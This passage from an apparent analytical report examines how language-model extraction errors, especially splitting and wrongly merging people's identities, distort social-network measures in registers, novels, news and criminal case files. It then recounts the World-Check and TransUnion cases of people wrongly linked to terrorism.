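| Error in the size of all clubs | 15% | 22% | 25% | 26% |

The extracted networks were consistently more fragmented than the real ones. For example, if a woman belongs to only one club and the software misspells its name, that single error puts her and the misspelt club in a component of their own, cut off from the club's other members. In the Southern registers, the average person belonged to only about two clubs, so many people were one or two mistakes away from being isolated.

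Denver's true network has only 11 components, so 47% more would mean only about five extra. But an analyst studying an armed group might read each extra component as a separate cell.

Cai and O'Connor suggest an F1 of about 92% as a guide to when an extracted network is good enough. They write that above this level most measures are off by less than 8%, and that the exceptions are the numbers of components and communities. Their tables show three more: the average error in club size, the size of the small components, and, narrowly, the share of pairs of clubs with a member in common. The other 12 of the 17 measures are off by less than 8%.

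The guide is useful, but 92% is only the lower limit of the top group. The errors grow fairly steadily as F1 falls, with no sharp change at 92%. The groups also mix networks from different books. If the Rhodesian networks rarely reached the top group, as the earlier scores suggest, part of the difference between groups comes from the books rather than from accuracy.

A model with a higher F1 could also produce a worse network. In the first tests on the Rhodesian book, using Google's text, GPT-4o had an F1 of 79% but got the sizes of the ten largest clubs wrong by 21% on average, while Llama 3 70B had an F1 of 70% and was off by 14%. Llama would therefore have been the better choice for someone who wanted to know which clubs mattered most.

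Analysts often also link any two people who share a club, a meeting or an address. Cai and O'Connor cite a study that identified emerging leaders of criminal organisations from the meetings they had attended together. All the ties in such a network are inferred. In Denver, almost half of all pairs of people had a club in common, so 1,352 stated memberships become about 31,000 ties between people. Errors multiply in the same way. If software misreads one line and wrongly puts someone in a club with 200 members, that person may gain up to 200 false ties.

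### Simulated errors compared with real ones

Cai and O'Connor tried to reproduce these distortions with four simulations, each set to the precision and recall of a real extraction. The first deleted true ties at random and added random false ones, much as the Lincoln Laboratory test did. The second also deleted ties at random but gave more of the false ones to people and clubs that already had many ties. The third attached every false tie to an invented node. The fourth imitated misspellings by moving ties from a real node to a new one. The table compares the simulations with the real errors for networks with an F1 between 40% and 76%.

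| | Real errors | Random ties | Ties favouring popular nodes | Invented nodes | Misspelt nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of components | +270% | +4% | +419% | +504% | +1,539% |
| Density | −35% | +25% | +18% | −63% | −66% |
| Share of nodes in the largest component | −17% | +8% | −7% | −20% | −42% |
| Average steps in the largest component | +11% | −5% | −17% | +34% | +18% |
| Error in the size of the ten largest clubs | 28% | 25% | 24% | 27% | 38% |
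| Error in the size of all clubs | 26% | 144% | 72% | 28% | 24% |

Simulations with random ties moved density, the largest component and the average number of steps in the wrong direction. To see why for density, suppose a program finds 80% of the true ties, and 60% of the ties it outputs are correct. It then outputs about 1.33 times as many ties as exist (0.8 / 0.6). A simulation that spreads these over the correct set of nodes makes the network 33% denser. But a real program might also produce 25% too many people and 25% too many clubs. The number of possible memberships then rises by 56% (1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56), so the network is about 15% less dense than the true one.

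The two simulations that added nodes usually matched the direction of the real bias but overstated its size. Cai and O'Connor's tables do not support their claim that the simulated bias was "over four times greater" than the real bias for every analysis. For density, the claim holds for networks with an F1 above 92%, but in the group with the lowest F1 the ratio is slightly under two. Across all the measures in that group, the typical ratio is about two for invented nodes and about three for misspelt ones. For the ten largest clubs, invented nodes gave almost exactly the real error.

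The exaggeration probably arises because each simulation introduces only one kind of error. In the simulation with invented nodes, every false tie adds a new node. Real software often attaches a false tie to an existing node, as it did half the time in the Tennessee sample. It may also misspell the same club in the same way twenty times, which adds one node rather than twenty. Cai and O'Connor recommend simulations that combine several kinds of error.

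These results weaken the case for random simulations in general, but they cast less doubt than one might expect on the Lincoln Laboratory's finding that hubs keep their high rank by degree. The nearest equivalent here is the size of the ten largest clubs, since a club's size is its degree. Random ties distorted this measure almost as much as real errors did. They were a very poor substitute for real errors across clubs in general because three random members completely change a club of two but hardly affect a club of 200.

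Cai and O'Connor did not measure betweenness or check whether the highest-ranked people kept their ranks. Random errors made the shortest paths between nodes shorter, while real errors made them longer, so betweenness could be more or less fragile under real errors than it was in the Lincoln Laboratory test.

The registers also lack much of what makes news difficult. They have one kind of relation, print people's names in full, and contain no denials, rumours or rival accounts. The models date from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably make far fewer mistakes on the same pages. An F1 of 92% is still hard to reach on news.

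### A sitcom and some novels

Edwards, Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *The one comparing narrative social network extraction techniques*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from the television series *Friends*. Another researcher had watched all 236 episodes and recorded 16,569 occasions on which two characters talked, touched or made eye contact. Edwards and colleagues used these records to generate 10,000 artificial episodes and compared the full network for each with two versions that take less work to produce. One, a co-occurrence network, linked everyone in the same scene. The other imitated the output of language-processing software.

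Rankings of the characters by degree, betweenness, closeness and eigenvector centrality correlated with the true rankings at about 0.8 on average. Density correlated at 0.95 or better. Edwards and colleagues concluded that automatic extraction is reliable for most purposes. Their main exception was local clustering, the share of a character's contacts who are in contact with each other. Its correlation ranged from −0.93 to 1, so in some episodes the order was almost reversed.

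However, Edwards and colleagues simulated the second version instead of extracting it with software. They assumed that a program would identify the wrong listener 30% of the time, choosing at random from the other characters in the episode. This is again random error on a fixed set of nodes, the kind that later gave misleading results for the social registers. Because the set of nodes is fixed, the simulation cannot include errors that add a node, such as splitting Ross Geller into "Ross" and "Mr. Geller".

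Edwards and colleagues compared real co-occurrence networks with the hand-recorded ones, and the results were good. Joey, one of the six main characters, never moved more than two places in the betweenness ranking of any season. But the scripts already labelled every speaker, and the researchers had cleaned up the variant names beforehand. A sitcom is also an easy case. In an average season, each pair of main characters interacted 81 times and each pair of minor characters about 0.01 times, so almost any method would find the six friends. When the researchers looked only at how strongly those six were tied to one another, the automatic versions agreed with the true network much less consistently. This second comparison is closer to an analyst's problem, since analysts often know who the main figures are and want to know which of them work together.

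A study of French novels tested the effect of real extraction errors, which the *Friends* study did not. In *Serialization and the Character-System*, Barré, Bourgois and Poibeau (2026) ran extraction software on three novels in which people had marked every mention of every character. In one of them, *Dans les ruines*, the software found 190 characters instead of 59. Most of the extra ones were fragments with few mentions, so they had little effect on a network of the 20 most-mentioned characters. The measured inequality in PageRank centrality among those 20 was only 3% too low.

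In George Sand's *Indiana*, the software found nearly the right number of characters, 77 instead of 81, but it split the protagonist into several people. This time the measure was 13% too low, and the three most-mentioned characters' share of all mentions was 24% too low. The damage therefore depends less on the number of surplus nodes than on whose name the software has split.

Barré and colleagues found a similar problem in *Le Mystère de la chambre jaune*, a detective novel whose villain goes by several names. The software treated him as three characters and ranked him far too low. When the researchers combined the three, the correlation between the software's ranking and a human reader's rose from 0.79 to 0.86. Across 12 novels, the software split characters more often than it merged them. This bias matters for intelligence analysts, who may be looking for the very people who use aliases.

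### News articles in 2026

The most similar test using newer models on news is in Solovev and Lasser's *Mapping Political-Elite Networks in Europe with a Multilingual Joint Entity-Relation Extraction Pipeline* (2026). They used open models from the Chinese Qwen family to build one graph from 300,000 Austrian press articles and another from 500,000 Polish ones. Their system can record 102 types of relation, compared with one in the social registers.

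The best model had an F1 of 63.5% on 74 hand-labelled German-language articles. The full system had an F1 of 53.0% on 100 Polish articles, or 35.2% when the relation's label had to be exactly right. All three scores are far below 92%, but are not directly comparable with the register scores because they come from different scoring rules, which did not test whether the system had linked each name to the right real person. The models were also not the strongest available in 2026. Still, if the pattern from the registers carries over, raw graphs of this quality would be badly fragmented.

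The system matched only 19.2% of the nodes in the Austrian graph and 15.8% of those in the Polish one to an entry in Wikidata, a public database of people, organisations and places. The rest were identified only by the name as written, so variants of one name could become separate nodes. Before analysing the Austrian graph, Solovev and Lasser merged 38 name variants into nine parties and 68 fragments into the 29 politicians they were studying, and corrected errors by checking the source articles.

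After this work, the graphs matched the public record well. Jörg Haider, the founder of the Austrian party at the centre of the study, came first on degree, PageRank and betweenness, and his betweenness was four times that of the next person. This is encouraging for software combined with human correction, but it is weak evidence of how well the software works alone. Haider was also an easy case because he was a dominant figure in the news.

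Some of the remaining errors would be serious for the people concerned. The system sometimes recorded opponents of Poland's Law and Justice party as its members when it processed sentences of the form "X criticised Y's party". It also mistook candidates for office-holders. Only 18.5% of the person-and-office pairs that Solovev and Lasser checked in the Austrian graph matched Wikidata, although vague job titles caused part of the mismatch. For their analysis of conflict between the Polish parties, they assigned 18 politicians to their camps by hand instead of using the extracted memberships.

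Solovev and Lasser had the model check each tie it had extracted from 20 Polish articles against the source article and delete any that the text did not support. This raised precision from 56% to 72% and lowered recall from 42% to 39%. The change is worthwhile for anyone worried about false accusations, but more than a quarter of the remaining ties were still wrong.

Solovev and Lasser say researchers must check extracted relations against the source text before drawing conclusions about specific people. That is feasible for one official, but not for all 1.37 million ties in the Polish graph.

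## Smuggling and mafia case files: when one person becomes two, or two become one

An analyst can check a tie against its source to confirm that the text states it, but that doesn't settle whether "the driver" in one paragraph is the same man as "the driver" ten pages later. This problem is common in court and police files, where one person may appear under a full name, a surname, an alias and a role such as "the defendant". Two research teams have recently used language models to build graphs from such files, one from American smuggling cases and the other for Italy's anti-mafia prosecutors.

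### Resolving references in smuggling cases

*CORE-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) describes a system that maps human smuggling networks from public US court cases. The system uses only the "Opinion" section of each case, which contains the narrative of the crime.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, first searches the text only for people. If it identifies "Y.", "the defendant" and "the driver" as the man the paper calls A.Y., it replaces each with "A.Y." It then searches the rewritten text for locations, and after that for routes, organisations, vehicles, means of communication and smuggled items. The team handles one type at a time because types are easy to confuse. "The van", for example, could be a vehicle or the place where smugglers are holding migrants.

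GraphRAG then extracts the graph from the rewritten text. The instructions define each type of entity and require the model to list people first, then locations and so on, before it looks for any ties. They also exclude courts, juries and other procedural entities, which appear constantly in legal opinions but are not part of a smuggling network.

Meher and colleagues compared CORE-KG with a lightly adapted GraphRAG on 20 cases of about 2,000 words each. They counted irrelevant nodes and duplicate nodes, meaning extra nodes for an entity already in the graph. Software grouped similar names, and an expert corrected the groups. In *LINK-KG*, Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera (2025) tested a successor system on 16 cases. It keeps a running list of aliases so that it can handle longer documents.

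| | GraphRAG | CORE-KG | LINK-KG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate nodes, 20 cases | 30.4% | 20.3% | not tested |
| Irrelevant nodes, 20 cases | 27.4% | 16.9% | not tested |
| Duplicate nodes, 9 longer cases | 36.0% | 26.1% | 17.8% |
| Irrelevant nodes, 9 longer cases | 40.7% | 22.8% | 17.6% |

In *Inside CORE-KG*, Meher and Domeniconi (2025) found that the system's two parts mainly reduce different errors. Removing the step that resolves references raised the rate of duplicates by 28% and the rate of irrelevant nodes by 4%. Removing the tailored extraction instructions raised duplicates by 4% and irrelevant nodes by 73%.

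### What a count of duplicates misses

None of these figures measures whether the ties are correct, because no checked graphs of smuggling cases existed to score the ties against.

The figures also leave out wrong merges. A program that combined everyone in a case into one node would have no duplicate people. The expert reviewed the names in the finished graph, where a node that wrongly combines two men has a single, normal-looking name.

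For one of the longer cases, CORE-KG's graph had 29 distinct entities and LINK-KG's had 52, not counting duplicates. CORE-KG had six irrelevant nodes and LINK-KG had four, so those don't explain the gap. Either CORE-KG missed or merged many entities, or LINK-KG added some that did not belong, and readers cannot tell which from the published measures.

Rewriting the text makes a wrong merge harder to catch. *LINK-KG* warns that "the driver" may be a detained defendant in one sentence and a patrol agent in another. If the model replaces both with the defendant's name, the rewritten text will attribute the agent's actions to the defendant. An analyst who checks the resulting link in the graph against that text will find it confirmed, and could catch the error only by reading the original court opinion.

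Some merges are deliberate. In one case, CORE-KG combined "relatives", "relatives of the aliens" and "family members" into a single node for a man's relatives, which Meher and colleagues count as a success. The merge makes the graph easier to read, but a ranking algorithm will treat several relatives as one well-connected person.

A year later, part of the same group did score ties, in *FineREX* (Feldman, Meher and Domeniconi, 2026). Two students labelled 2,591 ties in 512 passages from smuggling cases, each one to three sentences long. Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind CORE-KG, found 15% of the ties in the test passages, and 53% of those it extracted were right, for an F1 of 23%. A much smaller model that the team trained on the labelled passages found 57% of the ties, with the same precision. Because the passages were so short, the test did not cover linking names across a document. Perfect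 entity resolution would remove duplicates, but it could not restore ties that the model missed, and nearly half of the ties that the better model extracted were wrong.

### The anti-mafia directorate's files

Italy's National Anti-Mafia and Counter-Terrorism Directorate coordinates district prosecutors' investigations and maintains a national database of their case documents. *Secure-by-Design Re-Engineering of Anti-Mafia Processes and Investigative Workflows* (2026), by Varlese, Romano and colleagues, describes a framework for turning those documents into a graph. The extraction problem is the same as in open-source intelligence, although these files are confidential.

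The documents may not leave certified secure systems, so the team could not use GPT or any other cloud service. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs offline on modest hardware, and trained it on 1,500 hand-labelled samples to find names. The framework expands police abbreviations, resolves references by rewriting the text, and extracts triples, storing with each one the words that led the model to extract it. This is better provenance than most of the systems described so far provide, although the stored words come from text that the model has already rewritten.

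Rules then check only the form of each triple, such as whether a permitted relation joins two permitted types of entity, so a false triple in the right format passes. If a triple fails, the framework sends it back to the model for repair instead of discarding it.

The only reported result comes from a ten-page interrogation report that prosecutors in Catania wrote in January 1998. The framework extracted 120 nodes and 393 ties from it. Varlese and colleagues give no precision or recall, and their list of crimes found in the report wrongly includes "investigation". They conclude that small models can process such texts effectively, but one unscored document is weak evidence for that. In the test by Feldman and colleagues, the same small model had an F1 of 25% for ties before the team trained it. The Italian framework has a different task and uses more steps and worked examples, but that low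 score is still a reason to test it properly.

The paper also suggests using the distance between nodes to find ones that analysts could merge. In mafia files, this could lead analysts to merge two different men. Sicilian families traditionally name sons after their grandfathers, so two cousins may have the same full name, the same relatives and many of the same associates, which would place them close together in the graph.

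### Splitting and merging

Splitting divides one person's ties among several nodes, and merging collects several people's ties in one node. Misspelt names caused splitting in the social registers, while shared names are the usual cause of merging.

Suppose that Tomas Eddrup, the customs inspector in the invented sentence about Ilse Varnholt, has two colleagues, Anders and Bea, who know each other. A lorry driver in another city, also named Tomas Eddrup, knows two smugglers, Cato and Dunja, who know each other. The true network is two separate triangles. No one is on the shortest path between two other people, so everyone's betweenness is 0.

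If the software merges the two Eddrups, the new node is the only link between the triangles. It lies on the only shortest path for four pairs: Anders and Cato, Anders and Dunja, Bea and Cato, and Bea and Dunja. Its betweenness is therefore 4, and everyone else's is still 0.

| | Two men named Eddrup | One merged Eddrup |
|---|---|---|
| People in the network | 6 | 5 |
| Ties in the network | 6 | 6 |
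| Eddrup's ties | 2 each | 4 |
| Eddrup's betweenness | 0 each | 4 |
| Separate groups | 2 | 1 |

An analyst would see a customs inspector who connects a smuggling ring to the customs service. No such person exists.

The usual checks would miss this error. All six ties are true, and a scoring program that compares names would give the extraction an F1 of 100%. An analyst who looks up Eddrup's four ties will find an accurate passage supporting each one. The analyst will catch the mistake only by comparing the passages and noticing that one Eddrup inspects cargo while the other drives a lorry.

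Splitting has the opposite effect. Suppose one corrupt inspector really does know all four people, but a court file uses his name in one chapter and "the inspector" in another. If the software treats these as two people, his betweenness falls from 4 to 0 and the two groups appear unconnected.

A person split into two nodes can still stand out. In one of the 20 smuggling cases, GraphRAG gave the main figure, A.Y., two nodes, "A.Y." and "Y.", and "Y." was still the most connected node in the graph. A split would be more likely to hide a courier with only two ties.

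### How far identity errors change a real network

*Impact of Entity Disambiguation Errors on Social Network Properties* (Diesner, Evans and Kim, 2015) measured both errors in large networks. It studied splitting in emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Many researchers had treated each email address as a separate person. Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, had 26 addresses, so this method would have counted him as 26 people.

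Months of partly manual work reduced 81,811 addresses to 15,526 nodes, and 978 separate components to five. Part of the drop came from excluding addresses outside the company rather than from merging addresses that belonged to the same person. The errors had fairly little effect on how the best-known people ranked. Lay ranked second on betweenness after the cleaning, as one of his addresses had in the raw data. But the top-ranked address in the raw data belonged to Jeff Dasovich, an executive who was not in the top five after the cleaning.

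To study merging, Diesner and colleagues built a network of co-authors from 101,162 scientific papers about the brain. A program had already separated authors with similar names by comparing details such as affiliation, topic and co-authors, with a reported accuracy of up to 98–99%. The team compared this network with one built by a common shortcut, which treats everyone with the same surname and first initial as one person.

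| | Authors separated by program | Surname and first initial |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 258,971 | 182,421 |
| Ties | 1,335,366 | 1,303,957 |
| Separate components | 10,182 | 3,100 |
| Average steps between authors | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Chance that two co-authors of one person have also written together | 39% | 19% |
| Highest betweenness | A. W. Toga | J. Wang |

The number of ties fell by only 2%, but more than two-thirds of the components disappeared because merged authors linked groups of scientists who had never worked together. The chance that two of a person's co-authors had also worked together halved, since one J. Wang's co-authors had usually never met another's.

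On each of the four centrality measures, none of the five highest-ranked scientists in the more accurate network remained in the top five in the less accurate one. Their replacements were mostly entries such as "Wang, J.", "Lee, J." and "Zhang, J.", each of which combined many people.

The Lincoln Laboratory's simulation of random errors did not include false hubs like these. When one person appears to have far more ties than everyone else, an analyst should first check how common the name is.

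The surname-and-initial rule is too crude for any careful analyst to use today, but more sophisticated tools can still differ enough to change the results. *Understanding the Impact of Entity Linking* (2025) applied two established tools, at various confidence thresholds, to about 21 million tweets and built a co-occurrence network from each output. The choice of tool strongly affected the networks' size, connectivity and centrality scores.

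### Telling namesakes apart by context

Software can match names more accurately if it also uses the words around them. Entity linking is the form of entity resolution that matches a name in a text to an entry already in a knowledge graph. Ding, Bhadani and colleagues (2022), in *JEL*, explain why JPMorgan needed it. After news reports that Hertz had filed for bankruptcy, the bank wanted to know which of its clients supplied the company and might not get paid. It first had to link "Hertz" to Hertz Global Holdings, the car rental firm, rather than to Hertz Furniture System or Hertz Enterprise LLC. A wrong link would have led credit officers to look into the suppliers of a business that was not bankrupt.

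The bank's program first discards every graph entry whose name is less than 50% similar to the name in the article. For each remaining candidate, it compares the spelling of the two names, and the words around the name in the article with the candidate's description in the graph. It combines these comparisons into one score and accepts the link if that is above 0.5. In one example, an article mentioned David Davis, a British politician, and the graph contained David Davis, an American businessman with a farm. The names alone gave a perfect score, but the program also used the context and correctly rejected the link.

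On 424 test examples, the program had an F1 of 93%, against 76% for BLINK, a Facebook system that uses only context. The test was fairly easy because the examples and their labels came from close name matching, and each article mentioned both a person and a company. On a second set, which had no company names and less reliable labels, the F1 was 87%.

Context separates a politician from a farmer with the same name because they lead different lives. It helps much less with two smugglers who share a name and work the same border, and an analyst's files are mostly about people in the same line of business.

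Software should therefore be able to leave a name unresolved. *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data* (Pozzi, Barbera and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that can do this, built for Italian prosecutors who had more than a thousand chats from seized phones to examine. The program looks for the best match among the people already in the graph, then checks that match's score and its lead over the runner-up. If the match is too weak, the program marks the person as unknown and groups mentions that seem to refer to the same unknown person. Investigators can correct any of these decisions and open the original message.

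### Whose names get confused

Errors fall unevenly because names from different writing systems lose different information when software or clerks convert them into Latin letters. Different Chinese names often become identical, since the Latin spelling usually omits tones and cannot show which characters a name uses. Many Chinese people also share a few surnames. As a result, different people are merged into one, as in the network of brain researchers. Arabic names tend to cause the opposite error, splitting one person into several, because one name can have many Latin spellings.

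*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) measured the second problem using the names of people on the British and EU sanctions lists. Huyut invented bank customers with these names, some spelt as a Turkish bank would spell them, so that "Abd al-Rahman" became "Abdurrahman". There were 200 customers of each kind.

| Share of listed people found | Name matching | Name matching plus a language model's similarity scores |
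|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a name originally in Cyrillic | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

The software handled typing errors almost perfectly but missed nearly a third of the Arabic-origin names. In a knowledge graph, each miss would split one person into two nodes. So if newspapers in several countries have covered someone with an Arabic name, that person is more likely to look unimportant than someone whose name every newspaper spells the same way.

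Common names also cause false merges outside China and Korea. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who are both named Khalid Mehmood. Their fathers' names, addresses and national identity numbers differ, but a matching program that OpenSanctions, a public database of sanctioned people and companies, had used in production gave them a score of 0.98 out of 1 for being the same man. Newspapers rarely print an identity number or a father's name, so a program that reads news would have even less information to tell such men apart.

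In a test on thousands of pairs of records, that program wrongly matched about 62% of the pairs that were different. OpenSanctions had set its threshold low on purpose because human analysts reviewed the matches, but a graph that merges nodes automatically has no such review. The best language model in the test, GPT-4o, wrongly matched about 4% of the different pairs. The language models' errors were mostly missed matches, especially between names in different scripts such as Latin, Cyrillic and Arabic.

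Whether a graph splits one person into two or merges two into one can depend on the model as well as the name. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models could tell if two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. It used 601 real pairs, each written in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, and it almost never matched names of different people. Gemma-2-2b recognised 91.8% of the true pairs in Devanagari but also matched about three-quarters of the pairs that belonged to different people. An analyst who switched from Qwen to Gemma would go from a graph that splits people with Indian names to one that merges them. Both models are small and date from 2024, but a toolmaker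 who has to keep files offline may well install one of this size.

Qwen's main fault was a threshold that was too strict for Devanagari. When Gopal and colleagues adjusted it, the model matched 81% of the true pairs in a held-out set, up from 6%, but it also wrongly matched 5% of the pairs of different people, up from 0.8%. Among 10,000 pairs of different people, that would mean about 500 false merges instead of 80, each of which could create another case like Eddrup.

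## World-Check and TransUnion: people wrongly tied to terrorism

Intelligence agencies seldom disclose whom they have wrongly linked to a terrorist or a smuggler, so most of what the public knows about the harm from such errors comes from cases involving companies that sell similar information. Two are unusually well documented because the people affected went to court. World-Check, a database that banks use to vet customers, listed a London mosque under terrorism. TransUnion, a US credit reporting agency, put warnings on thousands of people's credit files because they shared a name with someone on a government sanctions list.

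Researchers compiled World-Check's profiles from open sources, and TransUnion's software compared names without reading any text, so neither product was a knowledge graph built by machine. But such graphs can make similar errors. World-Check relied on old news, and TransUnion treated two people as one, much as software might merge the two men named Tomas Eddrup.

### The mosque's profile

World-Check began in 1999 as a service for Swiss banks, which had to know who their customers were. Thomson Reuters bought it in 2011, and the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) now owns it. *World-Check* (Patrick, 2017), a lawyer's guide for people listed in the database, describes a research team that monitored sources in more than 60 languages and sorted people and organisations into categories such as fraudsters, money launderers and terrorists. VICE News, which saw dozens of the terrorism profiles,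 reported in 2016 that the database had more than 2.7 million entries, including over 93,000 under terrorism, about five times as many as in 2007.

It took little to get into World-Check, which listed holders of prominent public office as higher-risk customers, along with their relatives and close associates. One version included a nine-month-old girl whose father was 43rd in line to the British throne. Patrick adds that the company typically entered newspaper stories with few checks and seemed to have no process for updating a profile when the original story turned out to be wrong or went out of date.

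World-Check listed the charity that runs Finsbury Park Mosque, in north London, under the category "Terrorism". The mosque was once notorious for extremism, but new managers have run it lawfully since 2005, and the charity dates from 2010. The mosque's lawyer later told a court that the profile cited press reports and allegations from long before the new managers took over, according to *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017), a post on the media law blog Inforrm.

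Some of those old reports may well have been accurate, but they were mistakenly attached to a charity that did not exist when journalists wrote them. In a knowledge graph, a date on each tie or a separate node for the new charity could have prevented this, but only if somebody had added it.

HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014, and several other banks refused to take it as a customer. The mosque learned of the profile from the BBC in June 2015 and sued for libel the following March. Thomson Reuters admitted that it had falsely alleged grounds to suspect the mosque had continuing connections to terrorism, said it had not meant to suggest any current connection, and removed the allegations. Its lawyer expressed regret in court on 1 February 2017. The company paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism'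 allegation* (2017).

Middle East Eye's *UK mosque wins apology over 'terrorism' database listing* reported that HSBC had closed the mosque's account because of the listing. The statement in court said only that the mosque "infers" this. A British bank does not have to explain why it closes an account, so the mosque could prove that the profile was false but not that it caused the closure.

Thomson Reuters also paid damages to Maajid Nawaz, who chaired a counter-extremism organisation, and accepted that it had mistakenly categorised him under terrorism. VICE News' *Secret Blacklist Grows* reported that the journalist Azzam Tamimi received £15,000. Banks had repeatedly shut his accounts without explanation. Neither man had known he had a profile.

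Nobody knows how typical these cases are. Reporters for The Intercept's *Flimsy evidence and fringe sources land people on secretive banking watch list* (2017) contacted listed people in the United States, and none had lost a bank account. But people who know they are listed are a small and unusual sample, and someone whose loan application failed would rarely learn whether World-Check was a factor.

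### How one profile reaches thousands of users

LSEG now advertises more than 5 million records and more than 10,000 customers in over 180 countries and territories. Any customer that searches for a name can find the same profile. If five banks turn somebody away, all five may have relied on one researcher's reading of a few old articles, even though each appears to have weighed the evidence separately. GDELT's records had the same weakness when fifty newspapers reprinted one agency story.

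World-Check also has customers besides banks. Privacy International's *"Shadowy" risk mitigation industry spreads use of secret databases* summarises reporting that British police and intelligence, and the charity regulator for England and Wales, used it. An analyst who finds a charity in World-Check and then finds the old newspaper stories behind its entry could easily mistake them for two separate sources.

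Correcting one database may not be enough. Patrick advises people to check World-Check's competitors too, because they probably draw on the same sources. Errors can also last for years. In 2016 VICE News saw several terrorism profiles that nobody had updated for more than five years. LSEG now says it reviews 170,000 records a month. At that rate, reviewing 5 million records would take nearly two and a half years, even if no record was reviewed twice.

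A listed person could speed this up by complaining, but first has to find out about the listing. In 2017, according to Patrick, World-Check's terms required subscribers to keep a listing secret, and the company threatened legal action in its reports against any subscriber that told the person concerned. Banks have their own reasons for silence, including laws against "tipping off" people under suspicion. According to Mondaq's *What is World Check*, the company must tell people they are listed only if they ask, which someone who has never heard of World-Check has no reason to do.

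The policy seems to have softened. *World-Check Risk Intelligence*, an LSEG brochure for customers, says the company encourages them to tell people before searching for their names. This is only encouragement, and telling people about a search does not reveal what it found.

### Why users don't check

LSEG responds that a profile is a starting point. Under its contract terms, clients accept that they should not rely solely on the data when deciding whether to deal with someone, and should first make independent checks. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a competitor, says in its *Financial Crime Compliance Solutions Processing Notice* that customers must verify the data, may not use it as the sole basis for a decision, and alone decide what to do with the results.

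This defence has some merit, because the bank has met the customer and holds a passport number, an address and a date of birth, none of which a news article is likely to give. Krebs defended his own maps in much the same way, saying that a tie is a reason to look further. Yet Patrick points out that the natural way to check a profile is to ask the person about it, which World-Check's terms forbade. He also thinks that a company that calls its sources authoritative suggests that nobody needs to check.

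Money is probably a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank earns £100 a year from an account and would be fined £10 million if the customer was financing terrorism. Keeping the account for a year loses money on average if the chance of that fine is greater than 1 in 100,000. An investigation costing £200 in staff time would use up two years' earnings. The bank could therefore close the account even if it thought the profile was almost certainly wrong.

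So the provider saves money by leaving its customers to check the profiles, and customers save money by refusing anyone who has one. The listed person can lose an account even if nobody involved believes the allegation. Damages shift only a little of the cost back to the provider. World-Check reportedly had more than 10,000 subscribers when the mosque's case was settled, so the £10,000 in damages came to less than £1 per subscriber, excluding legal costs.

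### TransUnion's two-name test

The US Treasury keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans generally may not do business. In 2002 TransUnion began selling an extra service that searched this list whenever a business ordered a credit check. According to the opinions in the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the software compared only the consumer's first and last names with those on the list, although TransUnion routinely used details such as dates of birth and middle initials to match people with their other credit records.

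One of the first people to sue was Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944. A car dealer had received a report that matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. The jury awarded Cortez $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. The judge reduced the punitive damages to $100,000. In an unusual step, the jurors also wrote a note on the verdict form urging TransUnion to overhaul its practices. In 2010 an appeals court called the company's failure to compare birth dates "reprehensible".

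TransUnion began requiring first and last names to match exactly, and it described the person as a "potential match" instead of a match. Exact matching would have spared Cortez, whose surname differed by one letter. But it would also have missed a terrorist whose name a clerk had spelt slightly differently, and it did not help anyone whose name was identical to one on the list.

Sergio Ramirez had such a name. In February 2011 he and his wife chose a car at a Nissan dealership in California and agreed a price. The dealer ran a credit check, and the salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name. When he asked TransUnion for his file, the copy it sent did not include the warning. In a separate letter, TransUnion told him that he was a potential match but did not explain how to dispute it. He cancelled a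 trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the warning.

Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received a similar letter over about seven months. The jury awarded each of them about $7,300, or more than $60 million in total, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. That court also noted that TransUnion could not confirm that any warning it had sold was accurate, so the company had no evidence that its precision, a measure also used for extraction software, was above zero.

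### A false alert in a desk drawer

The US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that most of the 8,185 people could not sue for damages in federal court. The majority accepted that TransUnion might have broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". But it held that each person also had to have suffered a concrete harm.

TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, found that these people had suffered a harm much like defamation. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was literally true, but the Court answered that being called a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being called a terrorist. By the same reasoning, labeling a doubtful tie "possible" may not be enough to prevent harm.

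The other 6,332 had the same false warning in their files, but the two sides agreed that no potential creditor had received their reports in that period. Kavanaugh compared them to someone described in a defamatory letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer. If the risk of harm had been serious and imminent, they might have been able to seek a court order to prevent it, but not damages. He added that they had offered no evidence that they knew about the warnings, so if they won, many would first learn of their injury when a cheque arrived. If the award per person had stayed the same, limiting it to the 1,853 would have cut the total from about $40 million to $9 million.

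Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main dissent, which three other justices joined. He argued that the Act gives each consumer a personal right to accurate procedures, and that American courts had long let people sue over the violation of a personal right without proving further damage. He also thought the harm was obvious, because TransUnion had sent out false warnings about nearly a quarter of the group in only seven months and had sent the rest a letter linking them to terrorists and drug traffickers. Justice Elena Kagan, in a shorter dissent, asked why it was "so speculative" that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one.

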